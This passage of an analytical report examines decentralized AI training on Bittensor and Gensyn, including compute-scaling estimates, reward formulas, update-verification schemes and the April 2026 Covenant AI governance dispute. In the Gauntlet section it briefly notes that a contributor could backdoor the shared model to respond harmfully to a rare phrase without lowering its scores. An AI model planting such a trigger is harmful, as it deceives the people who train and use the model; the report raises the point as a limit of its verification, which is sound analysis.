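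The contest produced a good small model. Teutonic-I scores 75.3 on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B, with about an eighth of the parameters. dendriteholdings doesn't name the training data or say whether anyone checked it for exam questions, and a contest that rewards any improvement gives people little reason to check. Even if the score is sound, it is evidence for open competition and not for distributed training, because each challenger could have been trained in a single data centre. A contest also does little to make larger models possible, since one participant must be able to train the whole model alone. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a planned successor with 110 billion parameters, but at that point its weights were still random and training had not begun.

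Other Bittensor teams have briefly run larger models. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports that in May 2026 the developer Jon Durbin demonstrated training of a 176-billion-parameter model across four internet-connected nodes. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, gives more detail on a 100-billion-parameter test by the company Macrocosmos, which split the model into 16 stages as Pluralis does. Three copies of the 16-stage model ran on 48 older A100 chips. Compression cut each transfer between stages from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2, and the system ran at about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one place.

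The 65% is impressive for a design that many researchers had dismissed. But Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. At the run's average speed of 9,000 tokens per second, reaching Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken nearly four years. The company rented the chips in five American data centres, and it lists open participation and the use of consumer machines as later steps.

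### Finding enough computers

Epoch AI doubts that bandwidth will stop distributed training from growing. Several of the remedies can work together, and most runs so far have used only some of them. Getting enough chips is the harder problem.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier runs. Their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in about five years (Epoch AI gives five and a half). But five years of 20-fold annual growth would make the largest internet run more than three million times larger, and it is hard to see where that many chips would come from.

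Epoch AI used two existing networks to judge how large a decentralized training network could grow. One was Folding@home, the largest project of its kind, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. It peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A hundred days at that rate would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, found that a single site could already do more than twenty such runs every month.

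The more generous comparison is with Bitcoin, whose network contains roughly $30 billion of equipment. Bitcoin's machines can't train a model, so this figure only indicates how much hardware a token can fund. The same money spent on AI chips would buy a data centre capable of a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for a frontier model in 2025.

From these two cases Epoch AI concluded that internet runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000. It thinks the present growth could last three to six years. That seems too long, because at 20-fold a year even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. By then frontier runs would have grown nearly 100-fold and would still be about 20 times larger than internet runs. Growth may already have slowed, since another 20-fold increase would have produced a run of around 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, and none of that year's runs described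 here comes close.

Frontier companies are spending on a much larger scale. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 30 times the value of Bitcoin's equipment, but the commitments stretch over years and also cover running models for customers. About half of the total falls before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*. Current spending is a better basis for comparison. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends the value of all of Bitcoin's equipment in about nine months.

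### The case for idle chips

Optimists reply that the computers already exist. Gensyn has used the phrase "GPT@home", a reference to Folding@home, for the hope that ordinary people's machines could together train a leading model. Pluralis's method removes one barrier, because no participant needs enough memory to hold the whole model. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, leaving more than half to everyone else.

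Training over the internet could also be cheaper, because someone whose chip is sitting idle has already paid for it and may accept little more than the cost of electricity. Cruz wants to use older chips that the big laboratories no longer want, and chips that the owner can take back at short notice, which rent at discounts of up to 90%. He criticizes Covenant's design because renting eight B200s costs about $50 an hour, so although the rules let anyone join, "almost no one can". A single chip for Orion costs $1.25 an hour.

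Cheaper chips don't necessarily make training cheaper, however. A B200 does several times the work of an A100, so the A100's lower rent buys less computation. If distributing training across 10,000 nodes really takes six times the computation, the chips have to be at least 83% cheaper to break even. The best discounts are large enough, but they apply to machines that may become unavailable in the middle of a run.

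Large buyers have advantages that a network of small owners can't easily copy. Anthropic pays "significantly more" for short-term computing than for capacity under multi-year contracts, according to its filing, as reported by Nolan. A network that rents by the hour also pays the higher short-term rates. One that relies on spare chips has to find them, and most are not in people's homes. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

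Established AI companies can use distributed training too. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sets out a plan for one company to train a single model across 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would share 4,800 kilometres of private fibre with about 100 million times the capacity of a 60 Mbps connection. The network would cost around $410 million, adding less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. A company short of electricity in one place could therefore spread its training across several sites without involving anyone else, and it could also adopt any improvement that Pluralis or Covenant AI publishes.

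Decentralized networks could still train useful models that lag behind the frontier. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a fixed budget buys a better model each year, and Epoch AI expects internet-trained models not to trail too far behind. Clark can imagine many of them running on people's own devices while the largest proprietary models stay in the cloud. A network could train such models with a few hundred data-centre chips and no home computers.

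## Who runs, checks and controls Bittensor and Gensyn

Bittensor is divided into subnets, which are separate markets for particular tasks such as training a model or storing data. Each subnet's owner writes its rules, miners do the work, and validators score it to determine who gets paid. A validator's scores count only if it has stake worth at least 1,000 tokens, either its own or delegated by other holders.

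### How scores become payments

The network's main token is TAO. Since February 2025 each subnet has also had its own token, called alpha, and participants earn their pay in it. By default, according to Bittensor's *Emissions*, 18% of a subnet's new alpha goes to its owner, 41% to its miners, and 41% to its validators and their backers. About every 72 minutes, the blockchain's software divides the miners' share:

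1. Each validator scores the miners, and its scores add up to 1.
2. For each miner, the software finds the highest score supported by validators with at least half of the stake. That score becomes the miner's ceiling.
3. It cuts any higher score down to the ceiling.
4. It multiplies each remaining score by the validator's share of the stake, adds up the results for each miner, and pays the miners in proportion.

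Suppose two validators with 55% of the stake between them each give miner X a score of 0.9 and miner Y 0.1. A third validator, with the other 45%, gives X 0.2 and Y 0.8. Validators with at least half of the stake support a score of 0.9 for X but only 0.1 for Y, so the third validator's 0.8 for Y falls to 0.1. X ends up with 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.585, and Y with 0.1. X therefore receives 85% of the miners' pay. An average weighted by stake would have given X 58.5%.

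Disagreeing also costs the third validator money, because validators earn more when they back the miners who end up well paid. If these scores continued under the default settings, the third validator would collect only about 20% of the validators' pay despite holding 45% of the stake.

The ceiling exists to stop a minority from inflating the scores of its friends, and if the third validator were doing that, the result would be right. But the software has no way to detect which side is honest, so it protects a dishonest majority just as well.

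### Where the money comes from

Bittensor's chain issues about 3,600 new TAO a day, worth roughly $1 million at April 2026 prices. This TAO goes into pools where people can trade it for the subnets' alpha tokens, so a miner who wants to cash out sells alpha for TAO in a pool that the network keeps topping up.

A subnet's share of the new TAO depends mainly on the average price of its alpha, and falls if its owner withholds the miners' pay. Since July 2026, another rule has favoured subnets with larger shares. A subnet at the midpoint, normally the one ranked 32nd, keeps half of its weight when the TAO is divided. A subnet with twice the midpoint share keeps 89% of its weight, and one with half the midpoint share keeps 11%.

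A high price may mean that customers want what a subnet makes, or that traders expect the price to rise. The network also buys some alpha itself. TAO Daily's *Why NetTaoFlow Could Reshape Subnet Competition* explains that an earlier formula counted these purchases as outside demand, which made the price even harder to interpret.

Payments in new tokens are therefore a subsidy and don't show that anyone outside the network is buying its services. Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*, which an AI assistant drafted from a company announcement, mentions subnets with enterprise clients, but the $200 million is the value of staked tokens, not sales. Contributors to Covenant-72B earned new tokens, but its free licence lets anyone use the model without paying. The subsidy also shrinks over time. The rate at which new TAO is issued halved in December 2025,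 and unless outside customers make up the difference, miners' pay depends on the token's price.

### How few holders can form a majority

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, studied daily blockchain records of 121,567 wallets across all 64 subnets active at the time, from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets were enough for a 51% majority.

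These percentages make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Most of the wallets belonged to miners, who join to work rather than vote, and a validator's wallet can hold stake delegated by many people. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of everyone's share, is more informative. Its median was 0.089, the same as if about eleven equal holders owned all the stake. Six such holders could decide who gets paid, which is still very few for a network that compares itself to Bitcoin.

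Lui and Sun also found that miners' pay tracked their own stake (correlations of about 0.5 to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match) much more closely than their "trust" scores (0.1 to 0.3). They conclude that the network rewards wealth over quality. The evidence for this is weaker, because the payment formula uses the validators' stake and ignores the miner's. Well-paid miners may have more stake because they have accumulated the tokens they earned. The trust score also measures whether validators agree about a miner, which isn't the same as how good the miner's work is.

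Both researchers work at FLock.io, another crypto-AI company. Their data end the day before Bittensor introduced alpha tokens, so today's figures could be quite different. They propose capping how much stake counts for any one wallet. In their tests, the cap raised the share of wallets needed to form a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But a large holder could get around the cap by splitting tokens among many wallets.

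### How Gauntlet chose the updates

Covenant-72B needed a scoring system that could judge changes to a model while strangers were still training it. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe this system, called Gauntlet, which they first used to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves is one of the co-authors. Each round works like this:

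1. Participants upload their updates to cloud storage before a deadline. A validator checks that the updates arrived on time, have the right format, and come from a current copy of the model.
2. For a random sample of participants, the validator measures how well the model predicts some text, applies one participant's update, and measures again. It ranks the participants by how much their updates helped.
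3. The validator repeats the test on text that it had assigned to that participant. An update should help more on this text than on random text if the participant really trained on it. If it doesn't, the participant may have copied someone else's work and loses points.
4. The rankings feed into a long-running rating, much like a chess rating, and the updates of the top participants go into the model.

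The first run used the top 15 participants and squared the scores before calculating pay, so that someone with ten chips would earn more by entering one strong machine than ten weak ones.

Gauntlet tests whether an update helps, not how the participant produced it, so participants are free to find better methods. The first model scored within half a point of a conventionally trained one on three tests. The comparison wasn't tightly controlled, because nobody knew exactly how much text the participants had processed. In simulations, Gauntlet rated one participant higher for training on twice as much text and another lower because its model was three rounds out of date.

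Sabotage is harder to detect than laziness, because someone could train the model to respond harmfully to a rare phrase without noticeably worsening its average predictions. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may escape Gauntlet. For Covenant-72B, the team also rescaled the updates so that nobody could dominate their average by sending a very large one.

The scoring was also less decentralized than the training. In the first version, the validator with the most stake supplied the list of chosen participants and the saved copies of the model that newcomers started from. Lidin and colleagues describe this as a simplification that later versions could remove. They report that in the Covenant-72B run, a validator again selected the updates, and all of them passed through storage run by one company, Cloudflare.

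Other subnets have used different rules. Subnet 9 used to pay for the best complete model. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) report in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that this winner-takes-all prize encouraged people to hoard their models. Their replacement pays each miner in proportion to the work it contributes to a shared model.

### How Gensyn checks a stranger's work

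Gensyn started from a different problem. A customer pays a stranger to run a specific training job and wants to know that the stranger actually ran it. The customer could repeat the whole job, but then there would be little point in hiring anyone, and a full cryptographic proof would be far too expensive. Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, propose a cheaper method called refereed delegation:

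1. The customer gives the same job to at least two trainers and accepts the result if they agree.
2. If they disagree, a referee compares their records to find the first training step where the results differ. By halving the disputed stretch each time, a referee could search a million steps in about 20 comparisons.
3. The referee then finds the first operation within that step on which the trainers disagree, and repeats only that operation to see who is wrong.

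This works only if honest trainers get exactly the same numbers. Different chips often add numbers in different orders, and rounding then produces slightly different totals. Gensyn's RepOps software makes chips add in the same order so that honest trainers' results match.

Verde needs only one honest trainer, whereas Bittensor's scoring needs an honest majority of stake. This is an advantage, but the customer still has to find trainers who won't collude and who don't all rent machines from the same data centre. Hiring two trainers also roughly doubles the cost of computation. Running the referee on Ethereum would add another difficulty, because Ethereum's software has no built-in support for the decimal arithmetic that AI training uses. Even a perfect check shows only that the trainer followed the instructions, so a bad model trained on bad instructions would still pass.

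In Gensyn's RL Swarm trials, which began in 2025, participants ran their own language models, mostly small ones. The models worked on the same problems and learned from one another's answers. This produces many separately improved models instead of one large one, so the trials provide little evidence about whether "GPT@home" could work.

### The April 2026 dispute

Covenant AI ran three Bittensor subnets: Templar, which trained Covenant-72B, Basilica, which supplied computing power, and Grail, which handled later stages of training. On 9 April 2026, a few weeks after the model was finished, Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes his statement that Bittensor's promise of having no single controller "is a lie". Dare said that Steeves effectively controlled the Triumvirate, the group of three that approves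 changes to the network, and made changes whenever he liked. He also accused Steeves of four specific actions:

- suspending payments of new tokens to Covenant's subnets
- taking away Covenant's power to moderate its own community channels
- deprecating its infrastructure, meaning that he declared it obsolete, without its agreement
- selling large amounts of tokens, visibly and during disagreements, to put pressure on the company

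Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of Covenant's subnet tokens because the subnets weren't running and were withholding nearly all of their miners' rewards. He put the sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that Steeves called "genuine, honest criticism", but said he later restored that ability. He said he didn't know what the charge about infrastructure meant. He did not answer the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate.

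The two men's accounts of the payments may describe the same event. According to Learn Bittensor, from November 2025 to June 2026 a subnet's share of new TAO depended on how much people were staking in it compared with how much they were withdrawing. Selling a subnet's tokens therefore reduced its payments. Steeves is right that this took no special authority, though a sale by the co-founder attracts far more attention than most.

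TAO fell about 15%, from $338 to $285, within two hours of Dare's announcement, and later traded at around $262. TAO Daily, an outlet that covers Bittensor for its community, reported that Dare had sold too. Its article *The Bittensor Schism* cites blockchain records of sales worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, within hours of the statement. It also quotes another subnet owner, known as Fish, who says Steeves built the first versions of Templar and Grail and handed them to Dare. The sales hurt people who had backed Dare's subnets and are a good reason to question his motives, but they don't show whether he was right about who controls the network.

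### Who holds the keys

Bittensor's own documentation supports much of that complaint. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, which oversees the network's development, control all privileged operations, including changes to its code. Any two of the keys are enough to act, and there is no on-chain voting. Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) describes a Senate of leading validators that had to approve proposals, but the developers have since removed it. This doesn't prove that Steeves tells the other key holders what to do, but even if he doesn't, a group of three can change the rules for everyone. Taostats' *How emission is determined* lists three changes made between November 2025 and July 2026 to the formula for dividing new TAO.

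The same group can also cut off payments. In May 2026, Steeves announced that the network would block new TAO for subnets that were abusing the system or had no clear path to adding value. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Will Start Blocking Emissions on Bad-Actor Subnets Next Week* reports that the blocks would be temporary and decided case by case. *Bittensor Cleans House* later put the number of affected subnets at more than 50, many of them with no working code. The switch described in Bittensor's *set-subnet-emission-enabled* requires the Triumvirate's authority and stops new TAO from entering a subnet's trading pool, but leaves the alpha payments running. Steeves may well have been unable to suspend Covenant's payments by himself in April, but he announced the criteria for blocking other subnets' payments less than two months later.

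Astrid Intelligence, a company invested in Bittensor, took a more favourable view of the dispute, arguing in Morningstar's *Astrid Intelligence positive despite Bittensor volatility* that the network stayed up and that no single participant can disrupt its core functions. Covenant's departure shows that Bittensor can survive the loss of a prominent developer, but not what would happen if the key holders misused their power.

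Steeves responded to the dispute by tying ownership of a subnet to long-term commitment, an idea *BIT-0011* (gztensor, 2025) had proposed the previous July. Holders lock up a subnet's tokens in support of a would-be owner and gain "conviction", a voting weight that grows with time. Taostats' *Conviction* explains that once a subnet is a year old and total conviction reaches 10% of its tokens, the account with the most conviction becomes the owner. The existing owner's locked tokens count in full immediately, while a challenger's count for 68% after 90 days and 99% after a year. If the owner has locked 100,000 tokens, a challenger would need to have locked about 147,500 to take over after 90 days.

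This gives investors some protection against an owner who sells their holdings and leaves. It doesn't limit the Triumvirate, and TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* notes that takeovers couldn't begin until the Triumvirate enabled them.

A broader reform was still unfinished in August 2026. Under Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve a proposal. Up to 32 leading subnet owners and validators would then have one to two days to object. If 32 different people held the seats, 17 would have to vote against a proposal to stop it. That would be a real check on bad changes, but the Triumvirate could still block any reform it disliked.

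### Covenant-72B by each meaning of "decentralized"

Covenant-72B clearly passes the test of distributed training, although the participants relied on one company's storage to exchange their work.

Entry was also permissionless, although most people could not afford the required hardware, and only participants who scored well had their updates used.

A few parties controlled the training run. Covenant AI chose the model's design and training text, and it changed the training schedule during the run when fewer participants joined than expected. A validator chose whose updates to use, and the Triumvirate could change the underlying network. Contributors could leave but had no vote on how the model was developed.

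The case for shared ownership is weak. Contributors earned tokens they could sell or stake, which gave them an interest in the subnet's success but not part ownership of the model or a right to income from it. The tokens' value could also fall if a founder decided to leave.

Covenant published the weights for the finished model, intermediate versions and a chat version under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use and modify them, even commercially. Neither Dare nor Steeves can take back the copies that people have downloaded.
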